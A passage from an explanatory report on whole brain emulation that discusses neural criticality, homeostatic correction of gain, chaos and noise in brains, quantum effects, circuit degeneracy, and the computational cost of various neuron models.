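Sipling and colleagues suggest an experiment that could distinguish the two explanations, in which a drug slows the energy supply of cultured neurons. If the neurons are near a critical point, the power laws should soon disappear, but if the slow resources cause the power laws, they should persist over a wide range of doses.

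In a 2025 review, *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, Hengen and the physicist Woodrow Shew defend the hypothesis that healthy brains tune themselves towards criticality. They analysed 143 datasets published between 2003 and 2024 and concluded that the long disagreement over whether brains are critical came from a simple choice of method unrelated to how the brain behaves.

In an interview, Middlebrooks (2025), *Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew explore criticality and cognition*, Shew rejected the objection that no living thing could stay at an exact mathematical point. He argued that thousands of parameters control a brain, and many combinations of them produce near-critical activity. The benefits also fade gradually as a brain moves away from the critical point. An emulation whose errors offset one another may therefore land on another workable combination. But if every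 excitatory connection is too strong, the error pushes the network directly towards runaway activity.

Hengen also said that a rat's cortex moves away from criticality while the rat repeats a practised action, such as pressing a lever, and returns when the rat walks away. If so, copying a single value of m would not be enough. In a separate experiment, young ferrets looked at one pattern for hours. The further an animal's visual cortex was from criticality beforehand, the less its neurons changed. Hengen reported an almost perfect correlation, which is unusual in biology and needs replication. If this holds up, an emulation with the wrong gain might also learn at the wrong rate, even if its learning rules were correct.

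### Stimulating single neurons in awake mice

Most evidence about criticality comes from recordings of undisturbed activity, but *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* (January 2026) describes an experiment that added spikes to single neurons. Tiago Ribeiro, Dietmar Plenz and their colleagues gave neurons in the visual cortex of mice two extra proteins, one that glows when the cell is active and one that makes it fire in response to light. While a mouse rested, the researchers aimed a laser at one pyramidal neuron for a tenth of a second and filmed 100 to 300 others in a square 0.45 millimetres wide. They repeated this 100 to 150 times per neuron.

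Ribeiro and colleagues tried to stimulate 193 neurons in 11 mice and kept the 54, from six mice, that responded often enough. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the other neurons fired significantly more than before, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance, and fewer than 1% fired less. Because the films covered only about 5% of the neurons in the area, they estimated that stimulating one cell raised the firing of more than 450 others. The response grew roughly as the number of spikes in the stimulated neuron to the power of 0.28, so doubling the spikes increased the response by about 21%.

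The response also carried information about which neuron was stimulated. In seven experiments, the researchers stimulated up to ten neurons in turn and trained a program to identify the stimulated neuron from the activity of the others. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 10% to 25% by guessing. They had to discard between 10% and 70% of the most informative neurons, depending on the experiment, before the program did no better than chance. The information faded almost as soon as the stimulating light went off.

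To interpret these results, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a flat sheet of 90,000 excitatory neurons and varied its branching ratio. Close to the critical point (a ratio of about 1.007 in this network), the response grew with an exponent similar to the one in the mice, and the program was best at identifying the stimulated neuron. They also compared the critical network with one that had the same wiring but a branching ratio of 0.5. The number of neurons that responded to a given cell in one network was unrelated to the number in the other. A connectome alone would therefore not reveal which neurons have the most influence, and an emulation with a large error in gain could give that influence to the wrong cells.

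The match with the simulation is suggestive, but the experiment did not measure m in the mice. A neuron that fires slightly more often on average does not add a full spike every time, so the 450 neurons cannot be converted into a cascade of 450 spikes. The simulation also contained no inhibitory neurons. It reproduced the results only when its branching ratio was almost exactly right, whereas the mice responded similarly at different levels of activity. Earlier studies had estimated that a spike influences fewer than 1% of nearby neurons and causes strong local inhibition. Ribeiro and colleagues probably missed some inhibition, because a drop in firing is hard to detect in a cell that rarely fires.

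They also had to infer spikes from the glow. According to the editorial *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems*, both that kind of reconstruction and grouping activity into time bins can heavily distort the exponents in one related type of analysis. Ribeiro and colleagues found similar scaling in the unprocessed glow, so the reconstruction is a less likely explanation for their result.

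### How brains correct their own gain

If a 2% error in connection strength could tip the cortex into runaway activity, living brains would face that risk too, because synapses change as an animal learns and their molecules wear out and need replacing. Brains cope partly through homeostatic plasticity, slow changes in synapses and neurons that bring activity back towards a set level. In one form, synaptic scaling, a neuron that has been too quiet strengthens its excitatory synapses, and one that has been too active weakens them. *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis* gives its timescale in rodents as hours to days.

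When Zhengyu Ma, Hengen and their colleagues closed one eye in rats, avalanches in the visual cortex stopped following power laws, then recovered over about a day while the eye was still closed. *Tuning in on cortical circuit dynamics*, from the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, describes a similar recovery in the firing rates of rat neurons and in the correlations between pairs of neurons. Hengen and Shew would expect the power laws to recover if the brain actively returns to criticality. Sipling and colleagues reply that slow resources would also need time to build up again after such a disturbance. Both explanations involve slow processes that an emulation would need to include.

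If an emulation's connections start out 1% too strong, m is 0.9898 instead of 0.98, and the formula A = h/(1 − m) gives nearly twice the proper level of activity. Homeostasis then weakens the synapses until activity returns to its target, which brings m back to 0.98 if the input is right. The target does not have to be very accurate. If the engineers set it 10% too high, m settles at about 0.982 and the memory time at about 220 milliseconds instead of 200. Homeostasis could therefore replace the requirement to get the overall strength of the connections right within 2% with a much looser requirement on the target firing rate.

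The same mechanism could also introduce an error. If an emulation with a crude virtual body received half its normal outside input, homeostasis would restore its activity by raising m to 0.99. The firing rate would look right, but the memory time would have doubled, and a 1% error in connection strength would be enough to reach the critical point.

Homeostasis is also far too slow to stop activity that grows tenfold in a second. Faster processes, such as inhibition, would have to contain it for the hours or days that synaptic scaling takes. Engineers might avoid the problem by deliberately starting an emulation with slightly weak connections and letting homeostasis strengthen them. But the emulation would be abnormally quiet in the meantime, and learning in that state could alter some of its memories.

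Real brains correct some neurons' activity more than others'. Barnes, Sammons and colleagues (2015), in *Subnetwork-Specific Homeostatic Plasticity in Mouse Visual Cortex In Vivo*, tracked individual neurons in adult mice after removing one eye. Only some of the excitatory neurons recovered their activity, and the inhibitory neurons did not. Those that recovered had tended to be active together before the operation. An emulation that applied one rule to every cell could reach the right average activity with the wrong neurons active.

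The choice of homeostatic mechanism also matters. *Excitatory-inhibitory homeostasis and bifurcation control in the Wilson-Cowan model of cortical dynamics* compares several in a model of connected brain regions. Only some of them let all regions operate in the same regime when the regions received different amounts of input. For one mechanism, the result also depended strongly on the length of the simulation's time steps, so a numerical shortcut could undermine the correction.

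Even perfect homeostasis would correct only some errors, because it responds to how active a neuron is, not to what each synapse is supposed to store. If a scan recorded one synapse at twice its true strength and its neighbour at half, the neuron's activity might still be normal, and nothing would trigger a correction. The average strength of the connections could recover while a memory or a habit remained damaged.

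A frozen emulation, which has no plasticity, could not correct its own gain. Engineers could adjust it by hand, multiplying the connection strengths in each region by a common factor until the activity matched recordings of the living person. Those settings would suit the conditions in which the recordings were made. If input then fell well below what the person had been used to and stayed there for weeks, a living brain would readjust over the first few days, but the frozen emulation would stay too quiet until someone noticed and changed the settings again.

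## Does chaos make faithful emulation impossible?

Sandberg and Bostrom responded to chaos and noise by relaxing the standard an emulation has to meet. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2023. In AI Impacts' *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape*, he wrote that whole brain emulation "seems impossible on a (classical) computer", meaning one that isn't a quantum computer. This was one of a long list of opinions, some of which he expected to be wrong, but he had spent months researching it with a colleague, Aysja Johnson.

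Heninger starts from a difference between brains and computers. Electrons in a chip jostle at random, but engineers design each bit to stay firmly at 0 or 1. The bits therefore shield the program from the disorder beneath them, and a program that starts twice from the same state gives the same result twice. Heninger calls a shielding layer of this kind a non-chaotic mesoscale, and he thinks the brain has none. His argument has four premises:

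1. Brains sometimes amplify microscopic disturbances, such as the random motion of molecules, until they affect behaviour.
2. No intermediate scale, such as that of neurons or groups of neurons, shields behaviour from these disturbances.
3. A faithful emulation has to reproduce the effects of the disturbances.
4. Nobody can measure the disturbances or compute them.

If all four are true, faithful emulation is impossible. Heninger also mentions that nobody has managed to emulate a worm with 302 neurons, though AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) attributes this partly to a lack of funding.

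### Chaos at each scale

Heninger and Johnson's survey for AI Impacts, *Chaos in Humans* (2023), looks for evidence of chaos at every scale from atoms to societies. It relies heavily on a 2003 review of experiments.

| Scale | Evidence | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | Heat and quantum effects make their motion random | This is noise rather than chaos, though chaos could amplify it |
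| Large molecules | A protein in birds' eyes seems to amplify a quantum effect | Heninger and Johnson know of no example in the human brain |
| Single neurons | Some sea slug and lobster neurons show signs of chaos | The sea slug recording was short, and the lobster neuron can also fire regularly |
| Small networks | In connected guinea pig neurons, errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds | Connecting chaotic neurons sometimes makes them regular |
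| Sense organs | The retina responds chaotically to a light that flashes more than 15 times a second | It responds regularly to slower flashes |
| Whole brain | Electrical recordings of epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, with errors doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds | Researchers disagree about whether recordings of healthy brains show chaos or noise |

The retina experiment, on salamander larvae and people, is one of the clearest examples of chaos. Up to nine flashes a second, every flash produces the same response. Above nine, the retina has too little time to finish responding before the next flash, and its responses alternate between two forms. Above twelve, the pattern repeats only every four flashes, and above fifteen it doesn't repeat at all. This repeated doubling of the pattern's length is a classic route to chaos.

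Heninger and Johnson found the answer less clear than they had hoped. Both chaos and orderly activity seem possible at all or nearly all of the scales that matter for behaviour, and a system can switch between the two. This makes it hard to establish that an unbroken chain of chaos leads from atoms to behaviour. They think such a chain probably exists in at least some important part of the brain, some of the time, which is a much weaker claim than the second premise. If a chain had four links and each were chaotic half the time, independently of the others, all four would be chaotic at once only about 6% of the time.

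However, random molecular events can affect spikes without a chain of this kind. A few molecules can determine whether a synapse passes on a signal, and in Nolte and colleagues' simulation, the network amplified such events until its spikes bore no relation to those of an identical copy. So the first premise is probably true for spikes. Whether these disturbances also change behaviour depends on the processes that link spikes to behaviour.

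### Can averaging shield behaviour?

According to AI Impacts, small-scale interactions average out only if the scale at which one takes the average is not chaotic. This condition can hold even when the parts behave chaotically. The molecules of a gas collide chaotically, for example, yet its temperature and pressure are predictable. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) acknowledges in a footnote that predictable statistics can allow a coarser model that the small uncertainties don't affect.

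Averages over many neurons have some of this stability. Suppose that each neuron in a group fires 10 spikes a second, give or take 3. If the neurons vary independently, the average over 10,000 of them varies by only 3/√10,000, or 0.03 spikes a second. If each pair of neurons has a correlation c, the average over N neurons varies by

3 × √(c + (1 − c)/N).

With c = 0.01, this comes to 0.3 for 10,000 neurons and hardly falls for larger groups. Even a weak correlation therefore limits how much averaging can reduce the variation, though 3% is still small.

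A small variation can change a decision only if the decision is close. Suppose that a person picks option A whenever the activity favouring A exceeds the activity favouring B. If A leads by d on average and the lead varies with a standard deviation of s, the person picks A with probability

P(A) = Φ(d/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of three standard deviations makes the choice 99.9% certain, a lead of half a standard deviation makes it 69% certain, and with no lead it is a coin toss. Molecular noise might thus decide which of two equally tempting sandwiches someone buys, but it would hardly ever make a devoted parent abandon a child.

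Sensory input also limits the effects of chaos, as the simulations by Lajoie and by Nolte and their colleagues suggested. The neuroscientist Kanaka Rajan told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that neural circuits actively reduce their own chaos when attending to even subtle sensory input. Theorists predicted this effect before experimenters found it in recordings from several brain areas. The AI Impacts survey describes a similar effect in rabbits. Activity in the olfactory bulb, which processes smells, is normally chaotic but becomes periodic when the rabbit smells something it has learned to recognise.

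Heninger and Johnson agree that some human behaviour is predictable long in advance, so the second premise can be true only of other behaviour. But that includes some important decisions. Someone torn between two careers may choose because of a passing mood and end up with different friends, habits and opinions as a result. An emulation made the day before the decision might choose the other career.

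### One path or the range of likely paths

AI Impacts points out that even the most accurate copy of a brain, whether made of living cells or software, would stop matching the original within about a second. But an atom-for-atom duplicate of a kind person would surely be kind, even though its neurons soon fired at different times. If the duplicate doesn't need to match the original's neural activity to keep the original's values, neither does an emulation.

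*Misbehaving Machines* (Shores, 2011) illustrates the problem with a slot machine. A copy that paid out on exactly the same pulls as the original would let its owner predict the original's results, but the most important property of a slot machine is that nobody can predict it. A copy that had the same odds but produced its own results might be more faithful. By this standard, a faithful emulation needs statistical fidelity rather than trajectory fidelity, and the third premise is false because the emulation doesn't have to reproduce the effects of the particular disturbances that occurred in the original.

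The fourth premise is true, but it then matters much less, because a modeller who wants only the right odds doesn't need to know what each molecule did. In support of the premise, Heninger and Johnson point out that anyone who could track individual molecules could sort the fast ones from the slow ones and create a temperature difference without doing any work, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

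Shores expects random events to eventually turn the emulation into a different person from the original. That may well happen, but if the original's life could be run twice, random events would make the two runs diverge too. Safety depends on whether the emulation could become someone the original could not have become, or would have been much less likely to become.

### Can a random number generator get the odds right?

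Heninger anticipated this defence. He doubts that a deterministic model with a simple random number generator added could describe a person well, because it might get the probabilities wrong. Heninger and Johnson agree that simple chaotic systems have stable statistics, which a modeller can learn and imitate. But some systems are multistable, so they behave quite differently depending on how they start. Others are non-stationary, so their statistics change over time, perhaps unpredictably.

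The Lorenz system, a simple model of air circulating above a warm surface, shows what multistability looks like. Its equations are

dx/dt = σ(y − x),  dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y,  dz/dt = xy − βz.

Here x is the speed of the circulation, y and z describe temperature differences, and ρ is the strength of the heating. The constants σ and β are usually set to 10 and 8/3. With ρ = 28, the circulation keeps reversing at irregular times, and almost every starting point leads to the same long-run averages. With ρ = 24.5, some starting points lead to endless chaos and others to a steady circulation, so a modeller with perfect equations but a poor estimate of the starting point could get the long-run averages wrong.

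Random noise changes this, because it can push a system from one pattern into another, and its strength affects how long each pattern lasts. In many systems with weak noise of intensity D, the rate of escape from a pattern is roughly proportional to e^(−B/D), where B measures how hard the pattern is to leave. If B/D is 10 and a modeller makes the noise 10% too weak, the exponent changes from −10 to −11.1 and escapes become a third as frequent. If the pattern were a depressive episode, the emulation would typically stay depressed three times as long as the person.

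Heninger's fallback therefore identifies a serious way an emulation could fail, but doesn't show that it must. An emulation runs a model of the brain's dynamics rather than drawing its behaviour from a fixed table of odds. If the model includes whatever makes the brain switch between patterns, the emulation will switch too. AI Impacts makes no strong claim about whether the brain's odds themselves change chaotically, because this is much harder to establish than ordinary chaos.

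Heninger and Johnson argue that no simple model can adequately describe a chaotic neuron, particularly a multistable or non-stationary one, so modellers would have to simulate its proteins and perhaps even its atoms. Estimates of the computation required, collected by AI Impacts, run from 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second for a brain modelled at the level of neurons, and 10^43 for one that includes the random motion of its molecules. But chaos alone doesn't force modellers down to that level, because simple models can also be chaotic. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for a patch of neural membrane can be chaotic with only four variables, and the AI Impacts survey describes a three-variable model of a neuron that is both chaotic and bistable. Experiments are needed to determine whether a simple model produces the same behaviours with the same probabilities as the neuron it describes.

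Shores has a different worry about random number generators. Some neural noise may follow what the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot called wild randomness, in which extreme events are far more common than under a bell curve and the effects of one event return at irregular intervals long afterwards. But extreme events are easy to generate. If u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then tan(π(u − 0.5)) has infinite variance. It is usually small, but it is about 32 when u is 0.99 and about 318,000 when u is 0.999999. A generator can also produce noise with a long memory by adding together sources that change at different speeds. Measuring wild noise is much harder than generating it, because an event that occurs once in ten years will probably be missing from any recording of the living brain.

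Digital arithmetic can also distort the odds. One example is the rule that doubles a number and drops any whole-number part. In exact arithmetic, repeating this rule from almost any starting number between 0 and 1 produces values spread evenly over that range. A computer usually stores a number to 53 binary digits, and each doubling discards one of them, so a run that starts at 0.3 reaches exactly 0 at the 54th step and stays there. Adding a tiny random number at each step restores the even spread, so in this case a simple random number generator is enough to fix the deterministic model.

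### The quantum version

If the brain amplified quantum effects, a classical computer might be unable to reproduce even the probabilities of its possible behaviors. *Whole Bird Emulation requires Quantum Mechanics* (Heninger, 2023), a half-joking essay, uses birds' magnetic sense to argue that this possibility deserves attention. When light strikes a protein called cryptochrome in a bird's eye, an electron jumps from one molecule to another. Its spin, a quantum property, starts out opposite to that of its former partner. The earth's magnetic field alters how often the two spins become parallel. Parallel and opposite spins lead to different chemical products, and neurons in the retina respond to the balance between these products, which lets the bird see the magnetic field.

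The evidence for this mechanism is fairly good. Weak radio-frequency fields disorient the birds, as the theory predicted. The University of Oldenburg's *Quantum Birds* reports that researchers there measured the European robin's cryptochrome 4 and found it sensitive to magnetism in the way quantum theory had predicted decades earlier.

An emulation could handle such a sense easily, as Heninger acknowledges. Someone would calculate once how the balance of products depends on the magnetic field, and the rest of the model could use the result as an ordinary curve. Quantum effects would be a serious problem for emulation only if many particles in the brain shared one quantum state for long enough to matter. In a comment on the AI Impacts blog, Heninger explained that each particle adds three dimensions to the equation, so a grid with M points per dimension needs M^(3N) values for N particles.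 With 100 points per dimension, two particles need 10^12 values and ten need 10^60.

Nobody has found such a state in the human brain. The best-known proposal, which involves structural fibres called microtubules, is a minority view among neuroscientists. Heninger is sympathetic to quantum theories of mind but finds none of the current ones satisfactory. He argues that experimenters would almost certainly have missed a complicated quantum effect if one existed. His argument is a reason to keep looking, but it does not support the claim that emulation is impossible.

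### Does chaos do useful work?

AI Impacts suggests that chaos must be useful, because natural selection would otherwise have removed more of it. If some human ability depends on amplifying atomic-scale uncertainty, a computer might never acquire it.

One reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay replied on LessWrong that this gets the source of human ability wrong. People have travelled to the moon and survived in Antarctica, which nobody does by accident, so the reader argued that there must be an intelligible reason why brains can do such things. The reason is presumably that brains run learning algorithms that pick up regularities in the world, and programmers could write code that works on the same principles. In the reader's view, a random number generator could fill any essential role chaos plays in those algorithms, because chaos has no predictable useful consequences. The reader agreed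 that chaos prevents anyone from forecasting a particular person's exact thoughts days ahead, but thought it would be crazy to expect such forecasts anyway.

The argument from natural selection is weak because chaos could be a side effect. Networks in which strong excitation and inhibition nearly cancel can become chaotic whether or not the chaos is useful.

Some evidence suggests that brains use chaos. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a model by Yu Terada and Taro Toyoizumi, two neuroscientists at the Japanese research institute. They gave a chaotic network uncertain sensory information about where an object was. Different neurons stood for different directions, and the chaos kept changing which of them fired. Over time, the share of time each neuron was active roughly matched the probability that its direction was correct. If the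 object had a 70% chance of being to the north, for instance, the neuron for north would be active about 70% of the time.

In Terada and Toyoizumi's model, chaos is useful as a source of variety, which a random number generator can also provide. Toyoizumi said that the resulting probabilities were robust and nearly optimal despite the chaos. The network was itself a computer simulation, so a computer can evidently use chaos in this way. The model shows how a brain might calculate probabilities, but not that any brain does.

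The rabbits are a better counterexample to the LessWrong reply. The AI Impacts survey interprets each learned smell as an unstable periodic orbit, a repeating pattern of activity that the chaotic network can follow but that small disturbances would normally push it out of. If that interpretation is right, the chaotic activity contains the rabbit's memories of smells, and replacing it with random numbers would erase them. An emulation that kept the network's equations would also keep the orbits. Random numbers can therefore replace the molecular noise, but not necessarily the network's chaotic activity.

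Even if the reply is correct, it shows only that a mind as capable as a human is possible, not that a particular person can be copied. Some feature of a person's neural noise might contribute nothing to their intelligence but still affect how often they lose their temper.

### Cooled brains

Surgeons who repair the aorta near the heart sometimes cool the patient to about 18 °C and stop the circulation for as long as half an hour. At that temperature, electrodes on the scalp usually detect no brain activity. The operation can cause strokes or lasting problems with memory and attention, but patients who avoid these injuries generally wake up with their memories and character intact.

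Cooling wipes out most of the fast-changing state of these patients' brains, including spikes and voltages, so their brains restart from a different state when they warm up. If a person's character depended on the exact path of their neural activity, it should not survive this. Nor should it reliably survive if the brain were multistable in the most worrying way, where several characters are possible and only current activity determines which one a person has. Since the patients do keep their character, either the brain's structure fixes it, or the brain moves between patterns so often that its starting point hardly matters. This is good evidence that an emulation could begin with large state errors and still be the same person.

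A patient's recovery after cooling is not evidence that an emulation could have large parameter errors and still be faithful. The cold leaves the patient's synapses largely in place, whereas engineers would have to reconstruct them from a scan. The warmed brain also has its own molecular noise, so its recovery doesn't show that generated noise would work as well. And a family that finds the patient unchanged could easily have missed a moderate change in how often the patient makes a particular choice.

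### Weather and climate

AI Impacts argues against emulation by comparing it to weather forecasting. Weather can't be forecast more than about ten days ahead, although seasonal differences are predictable, such as Oslo being colder in January than in July. Beyond ten days, historical averages predict a given day's weather better than a detailed simulation of the atmosphere does. Similarly, after the first second, a friend's intuitions about a person might predict that person's behaviour better than an emulation could.

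That may be true of a single run, but meteorologists can run a simulation many times from slightly different starting points and count how often each kind of weather occurs. Engineers could do the same with an emulation. Simulations can also handle new conditions, as Linssen and Koene's comparison of weather forecasts suggested. A climate model can estimate the effect of more carbon dioxide than any weather station has recorded. An emulation would also serve a different purpose from a forecast, since people who want help from a trustworthy mind don't need to know what the original would have done on a particular day.

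A climate model gives the right averages only if its parameters are right. One scientist interviewed by The Transmitter made the same point about brains using the Lorenz system, a simple model of air convection. Nobody can calculate the system's state far into the future, but as long as its constants stay fixed, the state remains within a tiny fraction of the space available to it. Changing the constants can remove the chaos. If a modeller uses ρ = 20 instead of 28, the simulated air eventually settles into a steady circulation, however accurately the modeller measured its starting state.

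Brains tolerate some variation in their constants. Another scientist in the same article, who studies the nerve cells that control a crustacean's stomach, said that many combinations of cell and circuit properties give "good enough" behaviour, and that the animals cope with temperature swings of more than 20 °C. But an emulation has to meet a higher standard than being good enough for digestion. Two circuits can work well and still react differently to a disturbance, just as two healthy people can disagree about when to break a promise.

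Climate scientists also have an easier task than engineers emulating a brain would. They know most of the relevant physics, although they have to approximate small-scale processes such as cloud formation, and they can test their models against more than a century of measurements. The engineers would have only one dead brain and any recordings made while the person was alive.

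## Which biological details an emulation has to include

Engineers emulating a person would have to decide what to measure before they cut up the brain. If the model turned out to need the number of potassium channels in each neuron, and the scan had not recorded it, nobody could go back and measure it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the choice of details as a central unresolved question of the field and think only experiments can settle it.

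### Models of a single neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the simplest of the spiking models, treats a whole cell as a single point with one voltage V:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI.

V_rest is the resting voltage, I is the input current, and R is the membrane's resistance. The neuron fires when V reaches a fixed threshold. Suppose that the threshold is 20 millivolts above rest, that V resets to V_rest after the neuron fires, and that the time constant τ is 20 milliseconds. If RI is 30 millivolts, the neuron fires every 22 milliseconds, or about 45 times a second. If RI is 15 millivolts, it never fires.

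Simulating one millisecond of a model neuron with one variable and a fixed threshold can take as few as four arithmetic operations, according to Izhikevich's *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (2004). But the model has very few of the 20 features he listed of how real neurons fire. These include bursts of spikes, a delay before the first spike, a threshold that shifts with recent activity, and, in some neurons, firing in response to inhibition. Izhikevich called the model "one of the worst models to use in simulations" unless the aim is to prove theorems.

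His own model adds a second variable, u, which represents the cell's recovery after a spike:

dV/dt = 0.04V² + 5V + 140 − u + I,  du/dt = a(bV − u).

When V reaches 30 millivolts, it resets to c, and u increases by d. Izhikevich could reproduce all 20 features, though not all at once, by changing the constants a, b, c and d. The model uses 13 operations per millisecond. The constants summarise how a cell behaves and don't correspond to anything a microscope could measure. Engineers could fit them to a recording of the cell, but they would lack recordings of nearly all the cells in a human brain.

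Hodgkin and Huxley's equations describe the ion channels themselves:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L).

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. Each g is a maximal conductance, or how easily current would flow if every channel of that type were open, and each E is the voltage at which that current reverses direction. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates have opened. Each follows its own equation, with rates that depend on the voltage. If a drug blocks half of the sodium channels, a modeller can halve g_Na and calculate the effect. Izhikevich's constants can't represent the drug as directly.

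The extra realism requires between a few hundred and well over a thousand operations per millisecond. However, Skocik and Long found in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models* that the Hodgkin–Huxley and Izhikevich models require about the same amount of computation once the time steps are short enough for accurate results. The integrate-and-fire neuron still required the least.

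All of these models leave out the cell's shape. A compartment model includes it by giving each segment its own voltage V_k and channels, with a current between neighbours:

g_c(V_(k−1) − V_k) + g_c(V_(k+1) − V_k).

A branch of a dendrite can produce a local spike that never reaches the cell body, or respond strongly only when several of its synapses are active together. A detailed model may divide a neuron into thousands of compartments, but in many situations two to five are probably enough to capture the main interactions between the dendrites and the cell body.

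More detail doesn't guarantee more accuracy. *Is realistic neuronal modeling realistic?* tested three published compartment models of the large pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the cortex on three simple computational challenges, and concluded that such models work poorly outside the specific problems they were designed for. The neuron models in an emulated person would constantly run in conditions for which nobody had tuned them.

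The most detailed approach, molecular dynamics, calculates the forces on every atom. Its simulations usually cover picoseconds to nanoseconds of real time, or a few microseconds on the best hardware, but an ion channel often takes milliseconds or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect molecular dynamics to contribute only indirectly, by helping modellers work out the constants for simpler models.

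| Model | Captures | Misses | Operations per neuron per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | Adding up inputs, steady firing | Bursts, delays, shifting thresholds, dendrites | 4 to 40 |
| Izhikevich | The main firing patterns | Individual channel types, dendrites | 13 with coarse steps, up to thousands with fine ones |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | Spike shape, effects of particular channels | Dendrites | Hundreds to over a thousand |
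| Hodgkin–Huxley, five compartments | Also basic computation in dendrites | Fine branches, chemistry inside the cell | About 3,500 |
| Molecular dynamics | Individual atoms | Anything slower than microseconds | Out of reach for a whole neuron |

### The cost of a whole brain

For a human brain with five-compartment neurons, the data published with Zanichelli and colleagues' report give a total of about 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second. The neurons account for very little of this:

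- 86 billion neurons × 3.45 million operations per second = 3 × 10^17
- 170 trillion synapses × 80,000 operations per second = 1.4 × 10^19

Synapses take up 98% of the computation because the program updates each of them 10,000 times a second, even when no spike has arrived. Giving every neuron 50 compartments instead of five would raise the total computation by only about a fifth.

A program that updates synapses only when spikes arrive would change this balance. Between spikes, a model synapse follows a simple curve, so the program can calculate its state at the next spike without tracking it in between. If each synapse receives one spike a second and each spike takes 100 operations, the synapses need only 1.7 × 10^16 operations per second. The total falls to about 3.2 × 10^17, nearly all of it for neurons, and using 50 compartments would then increase the total almost tenfold.

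These totals describe a frozen emulation, which includes the brief changes in synapses that fade within seconds but leaves out long-term plasticity, neuromodulation and non-neuronal cells. The main reason for leaving out plasticity is that nobody knows which learning rule to program. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. A simple rule that needed 100 operations per synapse per second would add another 1.7 × 10^16 operations per second, about 0.1% of the larger total. A rule that tracked calcium inside each synapse might double the computing power needed.

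### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Modellers usually choose a neuron's constants by adjusting them until the model behaves like the recorded neuron. The basic weakness of this method is that very different constants can produce the same activity, a property neuroscientists call degeneracy.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modelled a circuit that drives muscles in a lobster's stomach. Three types of neuron in the circuit fire in turn, in a rhythm that repeats about every 1.5 seconds. The model had three neurons and seven synapses. The researchers gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, used five or six versions of each neuron, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

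About 20% of these circuits fired in the correct order. Prinz and colleagues compared 15 features of their rhythms, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters to find the circuits that a biologist could not tell from a real lobster's. All 15 features were within the normal range in 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of all those simulated. These circuits included every combination of the neuron models. Six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, from no connection to one strong enough to almost fix the receiving cell's voltage, and the seventh had to be weak.

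The researchers also tried a stricter match, picking one circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and looking for others within 10% of it on all 15 features. They found 633, and most of the synapses still varied in strength over the full range. Someone who adjusted a model until it matched one lobster this closely would still not know how strong most of that lobster's synapses were.

Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models is a good way to find out how much real circuits vary. But direct measurements support part of the conclusion. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness of a crustacean motor circuit* cites studies in which the activity of ion channel genes within one type of neuron varied two- to sixfold between animals, although their stomach rhythms were almost indistinguishable.

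A simple case shows why such circuits can fail differently. Suppose a neuron's activity depends on its excitation minus its inhibition. One neuron has excitation of 10 and inhibition of 8, and another has 4 and 2, so both have a net input of 2. If a drug halves the inhibition, the first neuron's net input rises to 6 and the second's to 3. Recordings of the neurons' activity without the drug would not have predicted this difference.

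Living crabs show something similar. In the study of crab circuits, the researchers also heated and cooled the circuits until the rhythm broke down, which happened at different temperatures in different individuals. In the cold, most circuits slowed and then lost one neuron after another in much the same order. In the heat, they failed in so many ways that the researchers could give no consistent description. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability in the Balance of Intrinsic and Synaptic Conductances*, another study of these crustacean circuits, explains that some disturbances can expose differences in conductances that normal activity hides.

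Different constants don't always lead to different failures. *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes* describes model neurons that behave alike until the potassium concentration around them changes. Some sets of constants then produce quite different activity, but others continue to match. *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation and modulation* reports experiments on pairs of neurons that inhibit each other and fire in alternation. The mechanism behind the alternation also affected how well it withstood changes in temperature and chemistry.

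This matters for alignment because a person's calm behaviour could hide similar differences. An emulation's impulse and its restraint on that impulse might both be too strong, so that it acted normally until exhaustion weakened the restraint. To rule this out, engineers would have to disturb the living person before the scan and the emulation afterwards in comparable ways, and compare their responses, or measure the constants directly in the tissue. Prinz and colleagues suggested that requiring a model to work under many neuromodulators might rule out some of the wrong solutions.

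For the crustacean circuit, engineers would most need to measure the ion channel conductances, judging by *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025). Fournier, Alonso and Marder built 100 models with similar rhythms but different conductances. For each model, they randomly changed either all the ion channel conductances or all the synaptic ones, by up to a chosen percentage, and counted how often the rhythm survived. In every model, it survived less often when they changed the ion channels.

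Fournier and colleagues' result is a problem for building an emulation from a connectome, because a connectome records synapses but not channels. However, the comparison was somewhat uneven, since the channel test changed 27 conductances at once in each model and the synaptic test changed only seven. The circuit also generates a rhythm, which depends heavily on the properties of its cells. In the cortex, where synapses are thought to store much of what a person has learned, errors in synaptic strength may matter more than this result suggests.

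### From milliseconds to weeks

A model that reproduces neural firing correctly for one second may still lack most of the mechanisms that make a brain change. These mechanisms work on different timescales, and the slower ones are generally less well understood.

Spikes and the currents behind them take milliseconds. Biologists know the equations for them well, so the main problem is finding the right constants for each cell. Some neurons also exchange current directly through gap junctions, tiny channels that join two cells, but many models omit these channels.

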